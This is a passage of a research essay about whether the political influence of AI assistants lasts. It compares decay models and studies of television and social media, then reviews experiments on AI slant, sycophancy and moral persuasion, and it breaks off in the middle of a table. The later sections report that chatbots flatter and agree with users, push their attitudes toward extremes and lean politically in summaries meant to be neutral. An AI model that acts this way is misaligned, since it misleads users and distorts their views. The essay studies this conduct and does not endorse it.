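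The two studies by Hackenburg and colleagues also differed in ways that could affect retention. In the 2025 study, the models argued about 707 issues and used one of eight strategies, chosen at random, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. In the 2026 study, all the models used the strategy that had worked best, which was to give as much information as possible. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. The debaters had picked the ten issues because they expected to argue them persuasively, and many participants took part in several sessions. If the effects of information last longer than those of other kinds of persuasion, as they did in Coppock's experiments, more of the effect would have survived in the 2026 study, even after one month.

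Fading seems likely to slow over time, since it does in both the advertising data and the opinion pieces. How much of an AI effect lasts is unknown, because no study has followed the same people at one week, one month and ten months. This greatly affects predictions for long-term use. If people have one conversation a month and 39% of the effect remains after each month, the total levels off at 1.6 doses. With the mixture of fast and slow loss, it levels off at about 4.6 doses, but only after years. If a tenth of each dose were permanent, the total would keep growing without limit in this model, and five years of monthly conversations would leave at least six doses.

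### Sleeper effects, remembered answers and dropout

All these calculations start from the immediate effect, but some effects might appear only later. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* explains that a sleeper effect can occur when a person receives a persuasive message along with a reason to disbelieve it, and later recalls the message without the reason. A user who distrusts chatbots might dismiss a chatbot's argument on Monday and repeat it in June, having forgotten where she heard it. Researchers who follow up only on the effects they find immediately would miss this.

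Evidence for sleeper effects is weak. Coppock notes that attempts to find them have usually failed, and his own experiments showed no delayed effects where there had been no immediate ones. However, he chose many of those experiments because their immediate effects were large, and they may not have given people a reason to doubt the message, which a sleeper effect requires. Baum and colleagues found that a Fox article's effect on views about marijuana rose from 0.13 to 0.21 SD over about two weeks, but the margins of error overlap widely and participants had chosen another article to read in between. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, a study of about 50 people, the effect was also larger after two weeks than immediately.

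An effect can also seem to last because participants remember their earlier answers and repeat them to seem consistent. If a quarter of people do this and the others retain only 20% of the effect, measured retention will be 40%. Coppock tested for remembered answers by changing the layout of the answer options in some of his follow-ups, which made a negligible difference. A stronger test would ask a random half of participants for their views both immediately after the conversation and at the follow-up, and the rest only at the follow-up. If the lasting effect is larger among people who answered immediately, answering helped preserve it.

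Participants are less likely to remember their earlier answers as the gap between surveys grows. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain by inattentive answers or a wish to please the researchers. But a long gap also gives participants time to encounter the topic elsewhere. Someone who has discussed rent control with a chatbot may start noticing articles about it, and her follow-up answer then reflects the articles as well as the conversation. This is still an effect of the conversation, but it is a poor guide to how well people retain an argument they never hear again.

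Dropout is a larger problem at follow-up than during the original experiment. In Baum and colleagues' two experiments on technology companies, 38% and 54% of participants returned after a week. Suppose a conversation initially moves views by 0.20 SD on average, but by 0.30 SD among the more interested participants who will later return. If those participants still show an effect of 0.15 SD a week later, dividing 0.15 by 0.20 gives retention of 75%, even though they kept only half of their own initial change.

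Coppock and the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues avoid this mistake by calculating both effects from the people who returned. The result may still not apply to those who left, and it can be wrong if the treatment affects who comes back. In the 2026 study, about 69% of participants returned, and the rate did not differ between those who had talked to AI and those who had talked to humans. The researchers report that AI's advantage over humans remained after statistical corrections for dropout. These checks provide less support for the 1.9 points, which come from a comparison with people who had discussed a neutral subject.

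Following up only the experiments with striking first results can cause an error in the opposite direction, making effects seem to fade faster than they do. Researchers who do this tend to pick experiments in which chance exaggerated the effect. Suppose a true effect of 0.10 SD falls to 0.06 by the follow-up, so retention is 60%. If chance raised the first estimate to 0.15, the follow-up estimate will still be 0.06 on average, and retention will appear to be 40%. Researchers can avoid this error by planning the follow-up before they see the first results.

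### From one conversation to daily use

Daily use could have a lasting effect even if the effect of one conversation fades. Hill and colleagues argue that a steady flow of messages can sustain short-lived effects for as long as the messages continue. The next table shows the level that the simple model predicts, as a multiple of one dose, for different intervals between conversations about the same issue.

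| Conversations about the issue | Half-life of three weeks | Half-life of three and a half months |
|---|---|---|
| Every four months | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Every month | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Every week | 5.1 | 22 |
| Every day | 32 | 153 |

The bottom row cannot be right for persuasive conversations. If each one moved a person's view 10 points on a 100-point scale, daily conversations would move it 320 points, even with the shorter half-life. Later conversations must therefore have less effect than the first, because people have heard the arguments before or because those arguments can't persuade them any further. The climate study suggests this can happen by the third message.

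How much less depends partly on how the change is spread across people. An average retention of 14% could mean that everyone keeps about a seventh of the original shift, or that about one person in seven keeps all of it and the rest keep none. In the second case, more of the same arguments may have no further effect on people who have already changed their minds, and the average will rise only if new conversations persuade other people.

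The top row is probably more realistic for many users. The person in the earlier example who has about 60 political conversations a year might spread them over 20 issues, which is one conversation every four months on each. With a half-life of three weeks, only about 2% of a conversation's effect remains by the next one on the same issue, so almost nothing builds up on any single issue. Effects could still build up in her general outlook if the assistant's answers on all 20 issues leaned the same way, because she would then be nudged slightly in that direction more than once a week.

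These levels are also multiples of a dose that nobody has measured for ordinary use. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their models to persuade people on one issue. Someone who asks an assistant to explain a tax proposal may get a balanced answer that doesn't change her view, and multiplying that effect by 32 still gives zero. If one answer does lean one way, the next may lean the other. Between conversations she will also hear from friends, newspapers and politicians, and their arguments may cancel the assistant's or reinforce them.

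Direct evidence on repeated AI conversations is scarce. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the effects of hidden arguments did not clearly grow from week to week over eight weeks, but the arguments were rare and brief. *Talk2AI* (2026) presents a dataset of 770 Italian adults who talked with AI in four waves, which researchers can use to study responses to repeated exposure. Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects they found.

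A trial that pays people to stop using AI for two weeks cannot reveal a permanent effect, and it can also miss one that fades slowly. Suppose regular use holds people's views 0.10 SD away from where they would otherwise be. Two weeks without AI would remove 0.036 SD of this shift if its half-life were three weeks, but only 0.009 SD if its half-life were three and a half months. Longer breaks with several measurements would help, because a fading effect would keep shrinking from one measurement to the next.

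## Checking expectations against research on television and social media

AI assistants are too new for anyone to have measured what 20 years of use does to people's views. Researchers have had much longer to study television and social media, where they also had to separate a medium's influence from ageing, events and people's own choices. Their studies give a rough idea of how large an AI effect might be and how long it might last.

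### Heavy and light viewers

The oldest approach is to compare people who watch a lot of television with people who watch little. In the late 1960s George Gerbner, a communication researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, began studying what he called cultivation, the idea that years of viewing gradually lead people to see the world as television portrays it. Crime is far more common on television than in life, so he expected heavy viewers to overestimate their chances of becoming victims. In surveys they usually did, but only slightly. When Michael Morgan and James Shanahan combined two decades of results in 1997, the average correlation between viewing and such beliefs was about 0.09. Someone who watches one standard deviation more television than average would score about 0.09 standard deviations higher on these beliefs.

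Critics doubted that television caused even this much. In a Toronto study published in 1979, Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald found that heavy viewers were more afraid of crime but also tended to live in more dangerous neighbourhoods. Controlling for neighbourhood removed most of the link. A confounder like this could explain the whole average correlation. If neighbourhood crime has a correlation of 0.3 with both viewing and fear, viewing and fear will have a correlation of 0.09 (0.3 × 0.3) even if television has no effect. Paul Hirsch then reanalysed General Social Survey data and found that the links nearly disappeared when he controlled for several background characteristics at once.

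Gerbner's group replied that an average near zero can hide opposite movements, because heavy viewing might move both liberals and conservatives towards the centre. They also pointed out that light viewers still watch a good deal of television and live among heavy viewers, so comparing the two groups understates television's influence. Both arguments are plausible, but more surveys of the same kind could not settle the dispute.

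Selection is an even bigger problem with partisan channels. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Gregory Martin says that the share of Republicans is roughly twice as high in Fox News's audience as in CNN's, largely because people who are already conservative choose Fox.

### Fox News arrives town by town

Cable television helped researchers avoid the selection problem, because people couldn't watch a channel that their local cable company didn't carry. Fox News, which is well to the right of the other main US television news sources, launched in October 1996 and was on cable in about 20% of towns by November 2000. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) compared how the vote changed between 1996 and 2000 across 9,256 towns, some with the channel and some without.

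Business deals partly determined which towns got Fox News. AT&T Broadband had bought a company that signed with Fox early, and it offered the channel in 32.5% of its towns. Adelphia signed late and offered it in 7.5%. People in all the towns grew four years older and lived through the same events, so these influences largely cancel out when comparing towns with and without the channel. The Republican share of the presidential vote rose by about 3.5 percentage points on average, and by 0.4 to 0.7 points more in towns with Fox News than in similar towns without it.

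Towns that were already turning Republican might have got Fox News sooner, so DellaVigna and Kaplan checked whether the towns with the channel had been changing differently before it existed. The estimates were −0.24 points for 1992–1996 and +0.26 for 1988–1992, neither distinguishable from zero. But the second estimate is compatible with an earlier drift of almost 0.8 points, which is more than the estimated effect of Fox News. A more convincing check uses the towns that got Fox News after 2000. These towns should not have moved towards the Republicans before then, and the estimate for them was −0.01 points, with a margin of error of about 0.24.

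The channel also raised the Republican vote for the Senate by 0.7 points, even though it hardly covered most of those races. This suggests a general shift in outlook, not just approval of one presidential candidate. By 2004 the gap between the towns had not shrunk.

The estimated effect depends heavily on the data. DellaVigna and Kaplan found no effect in an earlier draft. The result changed mainly because they gave more weight to towns with more voters and removed about 550 towns with unreliable records. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, later found that nearly 40% of the places recorded as lacking Fox News in 2000 actually had it. With better records, the estimate fell to between 0.26 and 0.36 points. Random mistakes of this kind should have hidden part of the effect, so correcting them should have raised the estimate. Either the mistakes were not random or chance had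 inflated the original figure.

### When nearly every town has the channel

Within a few years almost every cable company carried Fox News, so researchers could no longer compare places with and without it. Researchers studying AI will soon face the same saturation problem. Martin and Yurukoglu instead used Fox News's channel number. People are more likely to come across a channel at number 25 than at number 65, and cable companies often numbered channels in the order they were added. In the late 1990s that order depended on the timing of negotiations and equipment upgrades.

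Where Fox News's channel number was one standard deviation lower, people watched it for about 2.5 minutes more a week. The extra viewing raised the Republican presidential vote share by 0.3 percentage points among people whose viewing depended on the channel number. At that rate, an extra hour a week would raise it by about 7 points, but later minutes may have less effect than the first ones.

The method would fail if cable companies had given Fox News lower channel numbers in conservative areas. Martin and Yurukoglu found that the channel numbers did not predict how counties had voted in 1996. They also looked at satellite subscribers, who live in the same places but see a single national list of channels. These subscribers did not watch more Fox News where its local cable number was low, which they would have done if the number merely reflected local tastes.

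Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model in which watching Fox News moves people to the right, which in turn leads them to watch more of it. In the model, removing Fox News would have lowered the Republican vote by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The effect grew because the channel's audience grew and its coverage became more conservative. These figures are simulated, so they depend on how the model converts viewing into votes. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that the gap between towns stayed nearly constant from 2000 to 2004. The two results are compatible because by the end of 2003 more than half of the towns had Fox News, including many in the original comparison group.

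### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

Voting records don't show what viewers learned or how quickly their views would change back. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, tested this by randomly assigning what people watched. Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, reports that the two researchers recruited 763 people who watched an average of 14 hours of Fox News a week. They offered about 40% of these viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN instead for four weeks in September 2020. This group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week. They had to pass quizzes about the programmes to get paid, and answered an average of 12.4 of the 15 questions correctly, according to Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*.

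Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that the CNN group became 7 percentage points more likely than the other participants to support voting by mail and 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding. They rated Donald Trump about 3 points lower on a warmth scale, but the researchers detected no effect on whom they voted for. Their attitudes to race, policing and climate change stayed largely the same.

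Broockman and Kalla attribute the changes mainly to what each network chose to report. CNN spent much more time on the pandemic and Trump's handling of it, while Fox News concentrated on racial protests. Viewers learned different facts, and the CNN group also became more likely to think Fox News would hide bad news about Trump.

Two months later most participants had gone back to Fox News, and their opinions had largely reverted, according to Lempinen, but Kalla calls the later data inconclusive. Even if the effects disappeared, the trial cannot show whether people forgot what they had learned or Fox News persuaded them again. The difference matters for AI because people who stop talking to an assistant do not necessarily start hearing the opposite message.

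### A head start for Berlusconi's channels

The longest-lasting effect comes from television that carried almost no politics. In the early 1980s the Italian businessman Silvio Berlusconi assembled Mediaset, a network of channels that showed light entertainment and films, with no news programmes until 1991. It reached about half of the population with a good signal in 1985 and 98% by the end of 1990. Berlusconi entered politics only in 1993, when he founded the party Forza Italia.

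*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2018) compared municipalities with stronger and weaker Mediaset signals in 1985. Mediaset had taken over most of its transmitters from local stations, and the transmitters' locations might have been related to wealth or politics. The researchers therefore calculated how strong each signal would have been on flat land and used only the differences in signal caused by hills and mountains.

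In the 1994 election, a signal one standard deviation stronger in 1985 was associated with an extra 0.85 percentage points for Forza Italia. The effect was 1.02 points in 2008, although the same channels had been available nationwide for nearly two decades. It fell to 0.20 in 2013, when places with early access gave an extra 0.52 points to the Five Star Movement, a new populist party with a different ideology. Early access seems to have made people more receptive to populism rather than more loyal to Berlusconi or more conservative.

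Durante and colleagues used surveys of about 10,500 people, sorted by age in 1985, to find out who had changed. They compared people of the same age in places with stronger and weaker signals, so ageing and events could not explain the results. Early access raised support for Forza Italia by 7.8 points among people who were under 10 in 1985 and by 9.8 points among those who were 55 or over. The effect was not significant at the ages in between. The researchers knew where people lived when surveyed but not in 1985, so the figures for people who had moved may be wrong.

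Children and older people watched the most television, which probably explains the pattern, but television seems to have affected the two groups differently. People exposed as children later did worse on literacy and numeracy tests and were less involved in civic life, and Berlusconi was especially popular among voters like them. Older viewers became attached to the channels and went on to watch their news, which favoured him.

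This pattern does not fit the impressionable-years hypothesis well, since the hypothesis predicts a large effect on people in their late teens and early twenties. It also shows how a constant average can hide a change in who is affected. The total effect remained about the same because children reached voting age as the older viewers died. A researcher surveying viewers in 1986 could not have found the effect on voting, because the party did not exist yet. A panel study of AI should therefore measure interest in politics and trust in institutions as well as opinions on current issues.

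### Uncensored internet in Beijing

In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) report one of the longest randomised trials of internet access. They recruited 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave a randomly chosen group 18 months of free access to a tool for getting around China's censorship. For four of those months, they encouraged some of these students to visit Western news websites.

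Free access alone had very little effect. Nearly half of the students never used the tool, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked news websites. But students who were also temporarily encouraged to read foreign news kept reading it after the encouragement ended, and about 23% of those who had newly discovered it paid to keep their access after the experiment.

These students learned more about events that domestic media had censored, and became less satisfied with the government and more pessimistic about the economy. Across all outcomes, access and encouragement together moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th. If the answers follow a bell curve, this is a shift of about 0.2 standard deviations.

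Students with access may have influenced the control group, so Chen and Yang also studied roommates. When a student who read foreign news knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Spillover between roommates was therefore too small to distort the comparison much. But 1,800 students are too few to change what newspapers print or how the government behaves, so the trial cannot show what would happen if the whole country had access.

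The Beijing students kept their new habit after the encouragement ended, while most of the Fox viewers returned to their old one. This probably explains much of the difference in how long the effects lasted. Researchers who pay people to use an assistant should check whether they keep using it after the payments stop.

### Switching a feed on and switching it off

Social media companies use algorithms to choose which posts each person sees. To test whether this affects political views, academics working with Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. This feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, with the newest first. The experiment included more than 20,000 users on each platform. People with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but the researchers detected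 no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 US users of the social network X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Before the experiment, 76% of them used the algorithmic feed and 24% had chosen the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for some users and off for others. The table gives the effects of assignment in standard deviations.

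| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| All views on policies and current news (higher is more conservative) | 0.124 | 0.017 |
| Giving priority to conservative issues | 0.111 | 0.035 |
| Calling the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 0.083 | 0.000 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.123 | 0.007 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | −0.004 | 0.002 |
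| Engagement with X | 0.140 | −0.055 |

The estimated effect of switching the algorithm off on overall views is close to zero. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a change of about −0.12 SD, the change expected if switching it off had an equal and opposite effect to switching it on.

One likely reason is that the algorithm changed which accounts people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, it showed more posts by political activists and fewer than half as many by news organisations. A larger share of its political posts were also conservative. People who switched it on began following more conservative activists. Even their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched it off kept following the same accounts, so they still saw many of the same posts.

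Suppose an algorithm moves people's views by 0.12 standard deviations, with 0.02 coming directly from the posts it selects and 0.10 from accounts it leads them to follow. Switching it on produces the full 0.12, but switching it off removes only 0.02 because people still follow those accounts. A researcher who tested only switching it off might conclude that the algorithm hardly mattered.

The two groups of users might also have responded differently to the same change. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more likely to have a college education, and they may have wanted more control over what they saw. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for age, education and other measured differences, but accept that unmeasured differences could explain some of the asymmetry.

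Some effects are symmetric. Beckwith, in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, describes a ten-day trial in which Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues changed how much hostile political content 1,256 X users saw during the 2024 campaign. Seeing less of it made people feel warmer towards the other party by more than 2 points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel colder by a similar amount. All participants started from their ordinary feeds, and they had little time in ten days to change whom they followed. The trial did not establish whether the changes lasted.

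Deactivating a social media account removes more than changing its feed does. In 2018, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the US midterms, which reduced the polarisation of participants' policy views by about 0.16 standard deviations. In a larger trial, participants deactivated Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Leaving Facebook seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the result did not meet the strict threshold the researchers had set in advance. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that deactivation can have political effects because it also cuts people off from the accounts they follow.

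Trials that pay people to stop using AI have the same limitation as trials that switch off a social media algorithm. An assistant may have led someone to new newsletters, an online community or a political cause. She will still have these during a two-week break, and they may keep her views from changing. Researchers should therefore record where participants get their information before, during and after the break.

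### Small effects or short studies?

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether media and campaigns change many minds. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, make a strong case that campaigns usually don't. They combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own, mostly on letters, phone calls and visits from campaigns. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Contact many months before an election sometimes persuaded people, but the effect faded before they voted.

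Kalla and Broockman reject the common objection that their result only shows opposing campaigns cancelling each other out. They argue that opponents do not know who is in the treatment group, so they cannot aim their replies at those people. They suggest instead that most voters follow their party and have already heard the arguments. Consistent with this, campaign contact did persuade people in primaries and votes on ballot measures, where party labels give no guidance. People are also especially likely to ask Claude for help with ballot measures.

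However, years of daily exposure are very different from a few letters or a doorstep conversation. The long-term studies are more consistent with lasting influence, as the table shows.

| Study | Exposure | Effect | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| DellaVigna and Kaplan | Up to four years of access to Fox News | 0.4–0.7 points of the vote | No smaller four years later |
| Broockman and Kalla | Four weeks of CNN | 6–7 points on some beliefs | Mostly gone after two months |
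| Durante and colleagues | A few extra years of Mediaset | 0.85 points of the vote | 1.02 points in 2008, 0.20 in 2013 |
| Chen and Yang | 18 months of access, four of encouragement | About 0.2 SD | Still present at 18 months |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Seven weeks of X's algorithm | 0.12 SD | Not measured |

Most of the effects that lasted were in cases where exposure continued. Mediaset is the exception, since the gap between places remained long after everyone could watch the channels. But few studies follow effects for that long, and researchers and journals may be more interested in a surprising lasting effect than in its absence. Expectations for AI should therefore not rest on this one case.

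The same result can also look small or large depending on how it is measured. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News shifted about half a percentage point of a town's vote to Republicans, but most people in the town did not watch the channel. Among viewers who were not already Republicans, they estimate that it persuaded 3% to 8% to vote Republican if anyone who watched in the past week counts as a viewer, or 11% to 28% if only people who watched for at least half an hour at a time count. The effect was about 200,000 votes nationally and about 10,800 in Florida, which George W. Bush won by 537.

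The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues can shift within weeks, while political identity may take much longer. This fits the results from X and the CNN trial, where opinions changed but party loyalty did not. The idea that identity changes more slowly is still a guess, because neither experiment lasted long enough to test it.

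All of these comparisons can also miss society-wide effects. If Fox News changed what Republican politicians said or what other channels covered, it also influenced towns that did not receive it. But the possibility that a study missed a large effect is not evidence that there was one.

The evidence therefore supports modest effects that can last for years if people keep the same habits. The direct estimates for whole populations are about one percentage point of the vote or less, even after years of access. The much larger figure of 6.34 points comes from a simulation. A short AI study that finds no effect should not settle the question, but the research on television and social media offers little support for expecting AI to move the average person's views by 0.5 SD.

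### What may carry over to AI assistants

Self-selection almost certainly affects studies of AI use as it did studies of television. People choose their assistants and what to ask them, just as they choose channels, so differences between heavy and light users will be as hard to interpret as Gerbner's correlations between television viewing and beliefs.

Low exposure to political content is also relevant to AI assistants. The Beijing students had free access to foreign news but mostly ignored it, and most people use assistants for things other than politics. About half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from people's X feeds were political, while about 6% of US conversations with Claude touch on politics. Even an assistant with a strong slant would therefore have far fewer chances than an X feed to influence its users' politics. However, the Mediaset example shows that a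 medium can also affect politics through its entertainment or by replacing other activities.

Assistants may be more persuasive than television because they can respond to the exact reason someone gives for her view, which a presenter cannot do. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, one open conversation about basic income moved views by 0.36 SD, three times the effect of seven weeks of X's algorithm. But that assistant was trying to persuade people, and most assistants are not. A user also chooses the subject, whereas a Fox News viewer hears about whatever the channel covers.

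Personalisation could change the direction of the effect. Everyone who watches a channel sees the same programme, so researchers can record its slant and check whether viewers' opinions shift in that direction. An assistant that adapts to each user's politics may push users' views further apart, while one that gives everyone much the same account of an issue could bring them closer together, as Gerbner's group expected television to do.

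Many people trust their assistant more than a partisan channel, which might increase the assistant's influence, but trust may matter less than whether people hear facts their usual sources leave out. The Fox viewers changed some of their beliefs after watching CNN, even though their opinion of CNN did not improve.

The largest difference may be that so few companies provide the assistants. The Fox News effect was 0.13 to 0.19 points smaller for every ten extra channels a town had. Martin and Yurukoglu calculate that cable news channels could influence elections much more if fewer owners controlled them. A handful of AI companies serve more than a billion people, on both sides of politics, so a slant in one popular model could reach people who would never watch the same news channel as each other.

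This concentration also makes the influence harder to measure. Fox News spread town by town over several years, while a company can update an assistant for nearly all its users within days. Researchers may have to look for small, accidental differences in prominence, like those created by the channel numbers. For example, if a phone maker changes the default assistant on phones people already own, a researcher could compare how the owners' views change over the following years with how views change among people whose default stayed the same.

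## Judging the studies of ordinary AI use

Experiments on AI as a source, an adviser or a partner in thought have so far lasted minutes or weeks, while the research on television covers decades. Ageing a month doesn't noticeably change anyone's views, so it cannot explain the results of the AI experiments. News events and repeated questioning could explain them unless a study has a suitable comparison group, and several of these studies lack one.

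### Slant in neutral answers

An assistant can influence people without trying to persuade them. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues asked 1,912 Americans to read about two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. They randomly assigned participants to read summaries from Wikipedia, from GPT-4o with neutral instructions, or from GPT-4o with instructions to frame the events in a liberal or conservative way. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

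Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of the neutral AI summaries 3.57, a difference of 0.14 SD. The deliberately liberal summaries moved readers 0.28 SD in the same direction, and the conservative ones moved them 0.13 SD the other way. Random assignment rules out selection, and participants gave their opinions straight after reading, so outside events had no time to affect them. But if the four groups were equal in size, the effect of the neutral summaries could plausibly be from 0.01 to 0.27 SD. The comparison also can't show which source is closer to the middle. GPT-4o may lean left, Wikipedia may lean right on these two events, or both may be true.

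The neutral summaries had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when each group was analysed separately, and Shu and colleagues report moderate statistical support for no effect. This is hard to reconcile with an effect in the whole sample, which would require an effect in at least one group. But the subgroup results are weak evidence, because if each group made up a third of the sample, the experiment had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a 0.14 SD effect in a given group.

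The researchers chose events that few people know about. Daniel Karell, one of the researchers, says in Dolan (2026), *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that well-known events such as the September 11 attacks would probably have produced no effect, because people already have firm opinions about them. The estimate is therefore likely to be too high for famous controversies, but it may be about right for subjects people look up because they know little about them. GPT-4o also gave a liberal framing to many similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots, so someone who often asks it about history could be nudged in the same direction many times.

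### Political knowledge

Luettgau and colleagues compared chatbots with search engines, with knowledge as the main outcome. Participants rated true and false claims on four issues, researched two of the issues and rated all the claims again. The other two issues show how much ratings changed merely because people answered twice.

Doing research widened the gap between belief in true claims and belief in false ones by 0.26 in the statistical model's units. The chatbot and search groups differed by only 0.02 (plausible range −0.09 to 0.13). Chatbot users took 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 for search users.

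This is good evidence that one session with a chatbot did not leave people misinformed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that widespread concerns may be "somewhat exaggerated", and suggests that future research track long-term effects. But the researchers gave participants particular claims to check, whereas people at home choose their own questions. The experiment also left out models known for a strong political slant.

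In the institute's election survey, 47% of people who had used chatbots for political information thought the chatbots had influenced their perspective. Of these, 63% said the influence was liberal and 37% conservative. These answers show only what users believe about themselves.

### Agreement with users

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, reports three experiments with 3,285 people in which brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect.

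*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to affirm some participants' views and question others', and gave it no instructions for the rest. A control group discussed cats and dogs. Everyone rated their attitude and certainty before and after the conversation. Regression to the mean affects every group, so comparing the others with the control group removes it. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and healthcare, and the third added Claude and Gemini.

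The third experiment also compared agreeable chatbots that gave facts supporting the user's side with ones that only offered validation. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on extremity and certainty, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable. A company could therefore remove the compliments from its assistant and leave most of the political effect in place. People also saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased, so they may not notice when an assistant gives them only one side.

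Another experiment by Luettgau and colleagues seems to contradict this, but it could have missed an effect. They told GPT-4o to support the existing beliefs of some of their 1,711 participants, and found no detectable difference from ordinary GPT-4o. Their main measure was the average gap between belief in true and false claims, so if agreement made believers more convinced and doubters more doubtful, the two shifts could cancel out. Ordinary GPT-4o may also have often agreed with users already, which would have made the two versions more alike.

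Agreement may matter more for moral views, because people often ask assistants about quarrels when the other side isn't there to respond. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but on average the models judged the poster not to be in the wrong in 51% of cases.

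The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either an agreeable model or one designed not to be. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the agreeable model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than the other group did, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues published a version in *Science* in 2026 that added a third experiment and brought the total to 2,405 participants.

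The agreeable model endorsed users about as often as commercial assistants do, which brings the experiment close to ordinary use. However, everyone in the live experiment talked to an AI, so there was no comparison group without one. The average score for feeling in the right was about 5.2 with the agreeable model and 4.2 with the other. If people who simply thought the quarrel over would have scored 4.7, then agreement raised the score by half a point and the other model lowered it by the same amount. The experiment also measured people's intentions only minutes after the conversation and did not check whether they later apologised.

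Agreeable advice does not always entrench people. An abstract quoted by Human Progress describes an experiment with 1,500 people in 30 decision tasks from economics and the social sciences. The AI tended to favour users' initial leanings, yet on average its advice moved their choices away from them. Even a slanted answer may contain considerations a person had missed. But regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, so the result is convincing evidence of an effect of advice only if people who reconsidered without it moved less.

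### Certainty

Researchers also disagree about whether AI can make people surer of their views. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which 1,968 people discussed issues such as housing and immigration with GPT-4. The researchers told GPT-4 to either strengthen or weaken each person's view. Its attempts to weaken views reduced people's confidence in them, but its attempts to strengthen views had no detectable effect. In *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, Sevi and Mekik put the reduction at about 4 percentage points and say it persisted 10 to 21 days later.

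The lopsided result could come partly from the scale. A person who starts at 85 out of 100 can rise by only 15 points but can fall by 85. The scale cannot fully explain the result, because agreeable chatbots did raise certainty in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues. The models and instructions differed between the studies, and an AI told to strengthen a view may argue less effectively than one that supplies one-sided facts.

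Only 1,293 people took part in both waves, about two-thirds of the larger figure. If people whose confidence had recovered were less likely to return, the effect would seem to last longer than it did. The comparison group's conversations were non-political according to one summary of the experiment, but neutral discussions of the participant's own views according to the other. If discussing housing in itself makes people less sure, only the second kind of control would separate that from the effect of GPT-4's arguments.

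### Rules and consequences

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontology, which judges an act by whether it breaks a moral rule, and the other from utilitarianism, which judges an act by its consequences. Participants recruited online first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the models, chosen at random, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone once more. Of the 160 people recruited, the researchers analysed the 124 who completed all three waves and gave usable data.

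In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act does more good than harm. In the other half, it does not, so both philosophies reject it. The method, called process dissociation, uses this difference to calculate two separate scores:

utilitarian score = share of acts rejected when harm does little good − share rejected when it does more good than harm

rule score = share rejected when harm does more good ÷ (1 − utilitarian score)

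Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts that do little good and six of the ten that do more good has a utilitarian score of 0.3 and a rule score of 0.86. If she later rejects only three of the ten that do more good, her utilitarian score doubles to 0.6, but her rule score falls only to 0.75. A single scale from "rules" to "consequences" would not show that one score changed much more than the other.

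The next table shows average scores, which the researchers standardised so that one unit is about one standard deviation. The rows labelled "difference" show the change in one group minus the change in the other.

| Score and model | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
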